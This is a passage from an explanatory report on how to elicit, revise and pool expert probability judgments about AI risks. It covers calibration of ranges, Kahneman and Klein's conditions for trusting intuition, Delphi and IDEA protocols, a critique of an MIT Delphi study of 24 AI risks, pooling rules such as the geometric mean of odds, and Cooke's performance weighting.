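
The expert never gave this wider range, and it depends on an assumption about the shape of her uncertainty. Stretching the range in proportion is correct if the probability is spread evenly on each side of her best guess. But stretching it to 100% by the same rule gives about 3 to 53, which would make 60 break-ins impossible, and she almost certainly didn't mean that. If the probability instead tails off on each side like half of a bell curve, the multiplier is about 1.95 and the 90% range is roughly 0.5 to 59. Her four answers fit either assumption. The rule can also produce impossible values. If she had given a lowest number of 2 and a confidence of 50%, the lower end would have been about minus 12 companies.

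Organisers can catch most of these problems by showing the expert the stretched range and asking if she accepts it. Poor calibration is harder to fix. If the ranges she gives with 60% confidence contain the truth only 40% of the time, the stretched ranges will probably also be too narrow.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

An estimate based on long practice can look the same on paper as one based on a vague impression. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) looked for ways to tell them apart. Kahneman came from a tradition that studies errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein's approach takes a more favourable view of experts' abilities, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them usually requires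 making many judgments and getting prompt feedback on which were wrong. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

Some questions about near-term engineering may meet both conditions. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs, and learned within days how each turned out, may have a good sense of which runs will fail. A security tester who judges whether a current model can complete one step of a break-in may get the answer the same afternoon. Regularity is the harder condition to meet in both cases, because intuition formed on last year's models may be wrong about this year's. Organisers should ask which systems an expert learned on and, if possible, test the expert on recent ones.

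Forecasts a year or two ahead are harder to learn from, because the systems have changed by the time feedback arrives and a panelist may see only a handful of results a year on any one topic.

Questions about outcomes in 2100 fail both conditions. Nobody has seen enough similar centuries to learn what usually happens, and most people who answer today won't live to find out if they were right. A probability for 2100 can still fairly summarize good arguments, but then we should judge it by those arguments. An expert's long experience shouldn't add much to our confidence in a number they can't explain.

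One remedy is to divide a long-range question into parts that are closer to somebody's daily work, as analysts do when they break a cyberattack into steps. Some of the parts may then meet the conditions, but judging how they fit together usually won't, because nobody has had the chance to practise it.

### Tacit assumptions

People leave assumptions unstated, as they do tacit knowledge, and the two may feel the same to the person who holds them. We can tell that a cyclist knows how to ride because she stays upright. Forecasters who all assume that AI progress will continue at its present pace may feel just as sure of themselves, but we have no comparable test of whether their distant forecasts are right.

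Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for such assumptions in academic papers about existential risk from AI, meaning scenarios in which AI escapes human control and threatens all of humanity. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

They found that many papers measure AI against people, and treat success at games and benchmarks as progress towards general ability. A considerable share define dangerous AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without showing how machines could acquire these. Almost none discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data, investment and politics. One exception they mention is a paper by Thorstad, who argues that the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence ignores resource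 constraints and the limits to shrinking transistors.

Bareis and colleagues also found that probabilities and dates are very common in these papers, and argue that these numbers make the forecasts seem more objective than they are. Several papers cite the first AI Impacts survey as showing that experts give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061. A reader who sees 2061 in several papers may take it for an independent finding each time, when it always comes from the same wording of a question in that survey.

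The review is good evidence that these assumptions are widespread in the papers it covers, but it doesn't show that they are false. Bareis and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers need to prioritise. A philosopher who doesn't mention chips may be assuming an unlimited supply or may just be writing about something else. Not all the arguments need the assumptions that the review criticises, either. Dung, whom Bareis and colleagues quote, describes dangerous AI as better than people at things like planning, persuasion and hacking, and none of that obviously requires consciousness.

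Bareis and colleagues' choice of papers matters too. Their search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which people worried about these outcomes are more likely to use, and they acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside the two databases they searched. They also openly assume that attention to one possible future inevitably comes at the expense of others or of present problems. This empirical claim is questionable, since concern about distant risks could also lead to rules that help with present ones.

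An elicitation that turns up more assumptions than knowledge can still be useful, because it exposes those assumptions. Cremer and Whittlestone say that making implicit assumptions explicit is part of the purpose of their maps. Suppose an interview reveals that a panel's estimate of cyberattack risk depends on the belief that a large attack needs a skilled human team. The estimate is then less well supported, but the organisers can use tests of current AI systems to help find out whether the belief is true.

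Survey organisers can deliberately look for the assumptions behind forecasts. Bareis and colleagues end with a list of questions for readers of papers on existential risk, such as whether a paper takes the growth of AI abilities to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances. A survey could similarly ask experts how their forecasts would change if the supply of advanced chips stopped growing in 2028. No change would mean that an expert wasn't relying on chip growth, but if her probability halved, other people could ask her why she expects the growth to continue.

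A forecast rests on more assumptions than interviewers can examine, so they should focus on those that would change the estimate if false. Experts may keep an assumption even after someone points it out, just as long debates about AI risk have left some participants' worldviews intact. Organisers can still publish the assumption next to the estimate, so that readers who reject the assumption know to discount the number.

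## Letting experts revise after seeing each other's answers

An expert who can explain her estimate may still lack a fact that someone else on the panel knows. Organisers use Delphi studies to spread such facts around without putting everyone in one room. A typical study goes like this:

1. Each expert answers alone, giving a number and usually some reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends the whole panel a summary of the answers and reasons.
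3. Each expert answers the same questions again, changing as much or as little as she likes.
4. The facilitator repeats the feedback and the questions until the answers settle down or the planned rounds run out.
5. The organisers combine the final answers, often by taking the median.

RAND's first published Delphi study estimated how many bombs it would take to do a given amount of damage, according to *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014), a paper that models how people adjust their beliefs to one another's. The method is now especially popular in health care and nursing.

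Sources differ on how many rounds are normal. *Collective Cognitive Authority* (2012) gives a range of three to five, with four the most common. But according to *BARD* (2020), a paper on a group technique for building probability models, few studies go beyond two or three rounds, and most of the changes happen in the second. If so, a fourth round would change few answers and give busy experts another chance to drop out. Real-time Delphi has no rounds. Experts see the panel's answers as they come in and can amend their own immediately. This saves time, but the first few people to answer may influence the others too much.

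### What anonymity does and doesn't prevent

In an anonymous study, experts can't defer to the most eminent panelist because they don't know which answer is hers. An expert can also change her mind without embarrassment. *BARD* adds that experts who first answer alone give more independent and varied answers. They are less prone to social loafing (making less effort because others will do the work) and to anchoring on the first number someone mentions.

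But the feedback still shows how many people hold each opinion. An expert who said 2% and sees a median of 15% knows she is in the minority. If the others are as well informed as she is, their disagreement is some evidence that she has missed something, and it's reasonable for her to move toward the median. She may also move because she dislikes standing apart, and we can't tell from her new number which reason led her to change it.

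Fatigue can have a similar effect. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, notes that some Delphi studies include justifications of extreme answers in the feedback. This is sensible, since an outlier may know something the others don't. But if only outliers have to justify their answers, a tired expert can avoid writing a justification by moving her answer towards the middle.

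Dropout can produce apparent agreement even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose six experts put a risk at 5% and four put it at 40%, for an average of 19%. If three of the experts who said 40% leave, the average falls to 10% and the panel looks much more united.

### How the IDEA protocol differs

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that takes its name from its four steps:

- **Investigate.** Each expert looks into the question and gives a private first estimate, often using the four-step interval question described earlier.
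- **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group all the estimates without names, and the experts talk them over in a meeting, on a call or in writing.
- **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private estimate.
- **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates, commonly by averaging them.

During the discussion, the facilitator checks that everyone has read the question the same way and asks for evidence for higher or lower answers. The facilitator doesn't try to get the group to agree, and an expert who remains unconvinced can give her original number again.

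The early Delphi studies aimed at consensus, but many later ones don't require it, so the main practical difference between Delphi and IDEA is that experts in an IDEA discussion talk to each other directly. They can ask a colleague to explain a comment, while an expert in a Delphi study may wait weeks for a reply or never get one.

The discussion also brings back some of the problems of committees. Experts can tell who is senior and who is confident, and can often guess who gave which estimate. The second private estimate offers some protection, because an expert can go along with the group in the meeting and still record a different estimate. *Forecasting* describes the evidence on forecasts by interacting groups as mixed, but that evidence applies only indirectly to IDEA, where private estimates limit a dominant speaker's influence.

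### Whether revision improves accuracy

Averaging cancels some individual errors, so a Delphi study could look successful even if the feedback did nothing. Researchers can show that the feedback helped only if the panel's final answer is more accurate than the average of its first-round answers.

*BARD* cites a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi generally did better than both the first-round average and groups that interact freely, at least on short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. That is decent evidence for using the method on similar questions.

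Agreement reached after experts see each other's answers is much weaker evidence of accuracy for questions about AI catastrophes. When a panel estimates a quantity, one member may know a relevant fact that the others will recognise as important once they read it. There may be no such fact about the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, in which case the experts mostly learn what the others think.

Whether revision makes the average more accurate depends on which experts change their answers. Suppose four experts forecast how many companies will report an AI-led break-in next year. Their forecasts average 50, and the true number turns out to be 30. In the second round, some of the experts move their forecasts halfway towards 50.

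| Who moves | Answers | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first round) | 28, 32, 60, 80 | 50 | 52 |
| Everyone | 39, 41, 55, 65 | 50 | 26 |
| Only the two least accurate | 28, 32, 55, 65 | 45 | 37 |
| Only the two most accurate | 39, 41, 60, 80 | 55 | 41 |

The experts' answers draw closer together no matter who revises, but the average improves only when the less accurate experts revise more than the others. This could well happen if experts with good evidence keep their answers and those who were guessing change theirs, but it won't happen if the experts who know most are also the most modest.

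*Collective Cognitive Authority* also mentions research finding that Delphi-style studies made participants more confident. That is a problem if their accuracy doesn't increase to match. When all four experts in the example move halfway, each sees the others' answers getting closer and may become more confident, but their average is as wrong as it was at the start.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

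In June 2026 a team led from MIT published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The team asked them about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three.

To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Except in a general question about their top concerns, they rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

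The experts rated how severe each risk would be and judged who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the panel's answers. They also saw one another's anonymous comments, with a summary at the top. The example summary in the supplement is AI-generated.

For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. The researchers kept this description short because they worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts. They acknowledge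 that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
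| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The two lowest severity levels are nearly useless for rating harm across the whole world over five years. One expert pointed out that a lawyer who submits a brief with invented citations could easily cost someone $10,000 in one case. Experts who add up such losses have to put almost all of their points on the top three levels, which raises the average severity of even fairly mundane risks.

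### The severity results

The panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Raters | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
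| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, accident or their own goals. The researchers accept that the two categories overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI's help would plausibly belong in both.

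Because the risks overlap, we can't add their probabilities together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 24 estimates covered the same few disasters, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. The study didn't collect estimates of the combined probability.

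The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 15.1% to 27.5%. This shows roughly how much the average might have differed if the researchers had drawn another panel from the same sort of people, but it doesn't account for the possibility that such people are wrong.

We should also be careful when interpreting the estimated effect of mitigations. Each expert rated both scenarios, and it would be odd to say that sensible efforts achieve nothing, so some fall in the estimates was almost guaranteed. One participant wondered how much of the roughly five-point drop in her estimate for overreliance on AI came from a liking for round numbers. The researchers add that the risks with the highest initial estimates also had the most room to fall.

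### What counts as a catastrophe

On the study's scale, $100 billion in losses is enough to count as a catastrophe. That is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina and about a thousandth of the world's annual output. A newspaper reader who sees "21% chance of catastrophe" will probably picture mass death, though.

A million deaths is far worse than the financial threshold. American government agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million when they assess regulations, which would make a million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold. The researchers suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. So the top level contains harms of very different sizes, and an expert's probability depends a lot on which of them she has in mind.

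The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked where to put them.

Even the higher threshold may be too low for some risks. One or more experts treated $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year and argued in several comments that cyberattacks and scams involving AI already exceed that. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Someone else asked whether "harm" meant all the damage or only the difference from a world without AI. This matters a lot for cybercrime, much of which would happen anyway.

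The published figures are averages, which can hide this kind of confusion. Suppose a fifth of the raters think cyberattacks already pass the $100 billion mark and answer 100%, while the rest are thinking of a million deaths and answer 1%. The average would be 20.8%, almost exactly the figure for weapons and cyberattacks, though no rater would believe anything close to it. The real answers were surely less extreme, but the researchers report that experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe is.

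Estimates from forecasting tournaments are much lower. Some tournaments define a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. Both sets of estimates could be right, because the tournaments asked about a far worse event. The researchers call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard loose enough to treat 20% and 2% as consistent.

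MIT left out some of these caveats when it presented the study to the public. The paper warns that its percentages summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies, but the first takeaway on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, described the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The two frameworks the paper cites for these thresholds come from American agencies that manage dams, where the main concern is people dying in a flood. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable by any such standard, but it's much less obvious that a 10% chance of losing $100 billion would be, when the technology might also bring large benefits.

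### Who was on the panel

The researchers list several reasons their numbers may be too high. They chose specialists in AI risk, who know the subject but have no track record as forecasters. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Some panelists had nominated themselves and may be unusually worried. Of the 826 people the team invited by email or through referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

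Different groups of people rated different risks, which also affects the ranking. Environmental harm, for example, may rank where it does partly because of which 34 people rated it. Every expert considered all 24 risks for only one question, which asked them to pick the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but only twentieth for severity.

The severity scale may also favour some risks over others. The researchers suspect that experts can picture a million deaths from a weapon more easily than from a gradual social change. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and several experts said their answers about AI welfare reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left those answers out of the main charts. A facilitated discussion like the one in IDEA could have cleared up some of these misunderstandings before the experts gave their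 final answers, though it would be hard to organise for 272 people.

### The consensus rule

For the five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers counted an item as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. If the median was 4, for example, at least 90% of the experts had to choose 3, 4 or 5, and more than 60% had to choose 4. In the supplement, the second threshold is 50% instead, and the chart captions omit it. Whether an item with 55% of answers on the median counted as a consensus could therefore depend on which version the researchers applied.

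They found consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Experts probably agree more about clear cases, but the consensus rule may exaggerate the difference. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the item meets the 50% condition. An item with a median of 3 can fail even when everyone is within one point of the median, for example if 40% choose 3 and the rest split evenly between 2 and 4.

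The researchers write that items which pass reflect "genuine agreement rather than artefacts of aggregation". The rule can't establish that, because it uses only the final answers, and an item would pass just as easily if experts had deferred to the majority as if they had learned something.

The consensus rule also doesn't apply to the severity results, because the researchers thought it wouldn't suit answers in which people spread 100 points over five levels. They reported averages instead, so the 21.0% figure for weapons and cyberattacks is not a consensus in the study's own sense. The panel didn't converge on its top concerns either. Only 26.8% of experts included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three.

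### Learning or conformity

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives figures for how far the answers moved between rounds. The researchers have put their data online, so others could calculate this if the files include every round. For now, the best evidence is a selection of the experts' comments in the supplement.

Some of these revisions look like learning. One expert had rated schools and universities as "minimally vulnerable" to risks from several AI systems interacting. After reading the other comments, she moved them up two levels to "highly vulnerable", explaining that tutoring bots and grading systems could pass errors on to each other and leak student records. Another raised her ratings of how vulnerable some AI companies were to the spread of false information, because the companies might face lawsuits and fines. She probably wasn't only trying to fit in, since she rejected the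 panel's view that the public was extremely vulnerable, on the grounds that people already get plenty of misinformation from elsewhere.

Other experts moved their ratings away from the panel's or refused to change them. One raised several vulnerability ratings for overreliance on AI because she thought the other panelists had set them too low. Another kept regulators at "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that blaming them would be like blaming judges for crime.

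These comments show that at least some of the panel read the feedback and thought about it, but not how many did. The researchers chose three to five comments per risk, partly because they were clear and concrete, and an expert who quietly shifts to the median has no reason to write such a comment.

The design also made it easy for experts to leave their answers unchanged. The average expert claimed to know about roughly eight of the risks. Rating all eight in full required 224 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, plus 16 sets of severity probabilities. To spare experts from entering all this again, the researchers filled in their earlier answers in later rounds. This may have kept some experts from dropping out, but when an answer stayed the same, we can't tell whether the expert had reconsidered it or just clicked "next". Pre-filling probably reduced both conformity and learning.

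The AI-generated summaries may also have influenced the experts. An expert with little time might read the summary instead of the comments below it, and its wording would then affect her impression of what the panel thought. The supplement's example, a summary about AI systems with goals of their own, begins with the "concerned experts" and mentions the sceptics only near the end. One participant quoted a line from that summary and argued against it at length.

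A future study could test for conformity directly by randomly splitting the panel into thirds. One group would see only the other experts' numbers, another would see only their reasons, and the third would answer again with no feedback, to measure how much answers drift on their own. If the people who saw only numbers moved as far as those who saw only reasons, arguments probably weren't the main cause of the revisions. The study could also include a few seed questions with known answers, to check whether the experts who moved ended up closer to the truth.

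## Combining many judgments into one

After the last round of a Delphi study, the organisers still have a separate answer from each expert, but whoever commissioned the study usually wants one number. The organisers get it by pooling, which means combining the experts' probabilities with a mathematical rule. The choice of rule hardly matters when the experts roughly agree, but it can change the result by a factor of several when they disagree widely, as they do about AI catastrophes.

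### Three pooling rules

Suppose *n* experts give the probabilities p₁, p₂ … pₙ. The organisers can report:

- The median, which is the middle answer once they have sorted them all. If *n* is even, it is halfway between the two middle answers.
- The arithmetic mean, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The geometric mean of odds. They turn each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root: O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The pooled probability is O / (1 + O).

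Take two estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 0.12% and 20%, which are the median answers that a sceptical group and a concerned group gave after a long debate. The arithmetic mean is (0.12 + 20) / 2, or about 10.1%. With only two answers, the median is the same. For the geometric mean of odds:

- the odds are 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012 and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25
- their geometric mean is √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173
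- the pooled probability is 0.0173 / 1.0173, or about 1.7%

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the third rule as ordinary averaging of log-odds. On a log-odds scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%, so very small probabilities have much more influence than they do in an arithmetic mean. If the sceptics lowered their answer from 0.12% to 0.012%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the sceptics have good grounds for being so sure.

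The geometric mean of odds also has a property called external Bayesianity, which means that experts get the same result whether they update on shared evidence before or after pooling their answers. Suppose they all learn of an incident that triples the odds of a catastrophe. With the geometric mean of odds, they get about 4.9% either way. With the arithmetic mean, they get 21.6% if they update first and 25.1% if they pool first.

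*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, and the arithmetic mean gives 5.5%. If we think one of the two experts is right but have no idea which, we should give their estimates equal weight, which gives 5.5%.

The difference can determine whether a policy is worthwhile. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $101 billion at a probability of 10.1% but $17 billion at 1.7%. A $50 billion safeguard that reliably prevents the catastrophe is therefore worth buying at 10.1% but not at 1.7%.

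The geometric mean of odds also has a practical problem. If a single expert answers 0%, the pooled answer is 0%, whatever everyone else thinks. Organisers can replace the zero with a small number, but their choice of number affects the result. If one other expert answers 20%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a pooled answer of about 1.6%, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 0.05%.

The geometric mean of odds has performed best in tests on real forecasts, at least for short-range questions. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. An informal comparison on roughly 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus ranked the three rules in the same order, although giving recent forecasts more weight helped about twice as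 much as changing the rule. That comparison used only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it doesn't show how to pool an answer of 0.12%.

Some analysts also extremise the result, which means pushing it closer to 0% or 100%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that the arithmetic mean is, on average, not extreme enough. Suppose two experts start at 50% on whether a company will release a new model this year. Each hears a different rumour that favours a release by four to one, so each says 80%. Together the rumours favour a release by sixteen to one, or 94%, but the average of the two answers is still 80%. If both experts had heard the same rumour, 80% would be correct.

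Extremising is riskier for rare events. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power, and with a power of 2.5, which some forecasters use, 1.7% becomes 0.004%. This method treats 50% as the starting point and anything lower as evidence against a catastrophe. Someone who started at one in a million would see 1.7% as strong evidence for one. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* addresses this by including the starting probability in the calculation, and its methods can also make a pooled forecast less extreme.

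### How one number hides a split

A pooled probability can look like something the panel agreed on. Here are four panels of ten experts:

| Panel | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Six say 0.12%, four say 20% | 0.12% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Five say 0.12%, five say 20% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Four say 0.12%, six say 20% | 20% | 12.0% | 2.9% |

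A reader who sees only a median or mean of 10% can't tell the first panel, whose members agree, from the third, which is evenly split. A few extreme answers usually have little effect on the median, but when a panel has two camps, the median falls within the larger one. If two experts changed sides, it would jump from 0.12% to 20%.

Published medians can conceal wide disagreement in this way. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the same experts gave 30% or less.

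Averaging ranges can be even more misleading. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that AI will lead between 5 and 15 break-ins next year, and another is 90% sure of between 45 and 55. If the organisers average the lower ends and the upper ends, they get a range of 25 to 35, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the answer. If they instead average the probabilities the experts give to each possible number, the result has two humps, one around 10 and another around 50. This is harder to summarise but represents the experts' views much more accurately.

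### Uncertainty within experts and between them

When experts give ranges, organisers can work out how much of the panel's total uncertainty comes from each expert being unsure and how much from experts disagreeing. They start by averaging the experts' probability distributions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for combining forecasts, gives the variance of the result. If expert *i* has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the weighted mean of the whole panel, then:

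total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average of the experts' own variances. The second measures how far apart their means are.

Suppose two experts forecast the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Averaging their probability distributions with equal weight gives a combined forecast with a mean of 20% and a variance of 200. Half of that variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty (10² = 100), and half comes from their disagreement, because each expert's mean is 10 points from the combined mean (again 10² = 100). Two experts who both expected 20%, with standard deviations of about 14 points, would produce about the same total variance without disagreeing.

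LEAP's experts are about as divided as the first pair. Across all questions on which they gave ranges, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and differences between experts for 51%. The balance varies somewhat by topic. On AI-assisted working hours, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in forecasts for 2030. On the share of 2030 drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, differences between experts accounted for 59%.

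With an even split, the panel's combined distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. An expert whose colleagues are equally well informed therefore has reason to widen her own range.

The 49% and 51% are less precise than they look. Like AI Impacts, LEAP's analysts usually fit a curve to three points per person, in this case the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, and variance depends heavily on these tails. LEAP's report acknowledges that its results may be less reliable in the tails.

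The same calculation would also measure disagreement about yes-or-no events poorly. For the two estimates of 0.12% and 20%, disagreement accounts for only 11% of the total variance, even though one estimate is more than 160 times the other. The rest comes from uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, which would remain even if the experts agreed on its probability.

Forecasters seem to disagree less in fields with long records. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) pooled two sources of American inflation forecasts, one based on a survey of professional forecasters and the other on a statistical model. Disagreement between them averaged 7% of the total uncertainty, but was much higher in late 2008 and the spring of 2020. This is only a loose comparison with LEAP, because the paper used two sources instead of hundreds of people and didn't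 measure uncertainty by variance. But it makes sense that forecasters with decades of shared data would disagree most when a financial crisis or a pandemic made the data less useful.

To judge whether a combined distribution is too wide, organisers need to know how well calibrated their experts are. *Forecast combinations* explains that averaging the distributions of well-calibrated experts can produce an underconfident one, because their disagreement adds spread. If the experts are overconfident, the added spread can correct for this, but if they also all agree, the combined distribution will still be overconfident.

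### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, which the organisers mix in with the questions they care about. The seed questions have to come from the experts' own field, because an early study found that scores on general-knowledge questions didn't predict how well people did on questions in their field.

For each quantity, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks the true number has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true number 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

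The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, fit these percentages at least as badly as this expert did. Suppose Dana and Erik each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Dana | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
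| Erik | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |

Six of the ten true values fell outside Dana's 90% ranges, when she should have expected one. To score her, the analyst compares the observed share *s* in each interval with the expected share *p*, using the formula Σ s × ln(s / p). For Dana this is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45), or about 0.75. The analyst multiplies this by twice the number of questions to get 15.0, then looks that up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. A well-calibrated expert would get 15.0 or more only about 0.2% of the time. The same steps for Erik give 0.89, which a well-calibrated expert would reach or exceed 83% of the time.

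Ten questions make a coarse test. An expert whose 90% ranges contained all ten true values, with five on each side of her medians, would score 0.55, lower than Erik's score even though he missed twice.

Calibration alone would reward vague experts, since anyone can avoid surprises by giving enormous ranges. The information score therefore measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. Suppose a quantity could plausibly lie between 0 and 100. Dana's quantiles are 20, 30 and 40, and Erik's are 10, 30 and 80. The analyst uses the same formula as before, but now compares the probability in each interval with the interval's share of the whole range. Dana puts 90% of her probability into a fifth of the range and scores 1.16. Erik spreads the same 90% over seven-tenths of it and scores 0.21. In a real study, the analyst would average these scores over all the questions.

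An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. If these information scores were typical, Dana would get 0.002 × 1.16 = 0.002 and Erik would get 0.83 × 0.21 = 0.17, so Erik would have about 99% of the total weight. Dana's higher information score adds little to her weight because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The classical model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff. The organisers then use the weights to average the experts' distributions on the questions they care about.

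### Do performance weights work?

Dana's low score is realistic, since about half of the 320 experts in the 33 applications mentioned earlier scored below 0.005. In 25 of those studies, though, at least one expert scored at least 0.05, which passes the usual statistical test. Organisers probably couldn't have picked out these people by reputation. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, those who performed better tended to get lower ratings. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them worked about as well as weighting them equally.

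Colson and Cooke found that, overall, performance weights gave more accurate and more informative results than equal weights. The obvious objection is that the test was circular. The organisers used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to test them, which could make the weights look better than they were.

A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the results on the others. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, notes that various authors have tried this since he and his colleagues published their database in 2008. But most studies have few seed questions to split. Weights set with only a few questions barely distinguish good experts from bad ones, and if the analyst keeps only a few for testing, she can't tell which set of weights did better. Leaving out one question at a time also creates a bias. When the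 analyst leaves out a question that Dana got badly wrong, Dana's weight goes up just before the analyst tests the panel on that question.

Later work that considered every possible split of the questions found that performance weighting still did better than equal weighting, by a margin that grew as analysts used more questions to set the weights. In *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie, the performance-weighted forecast did somewhat worse on questions that hadn't contributed to the weights but was still better than the equally weighted one. In another test, researchers shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled experts differed less in performance than the real ones, which suggests that some experts are better than others at making these judgments.

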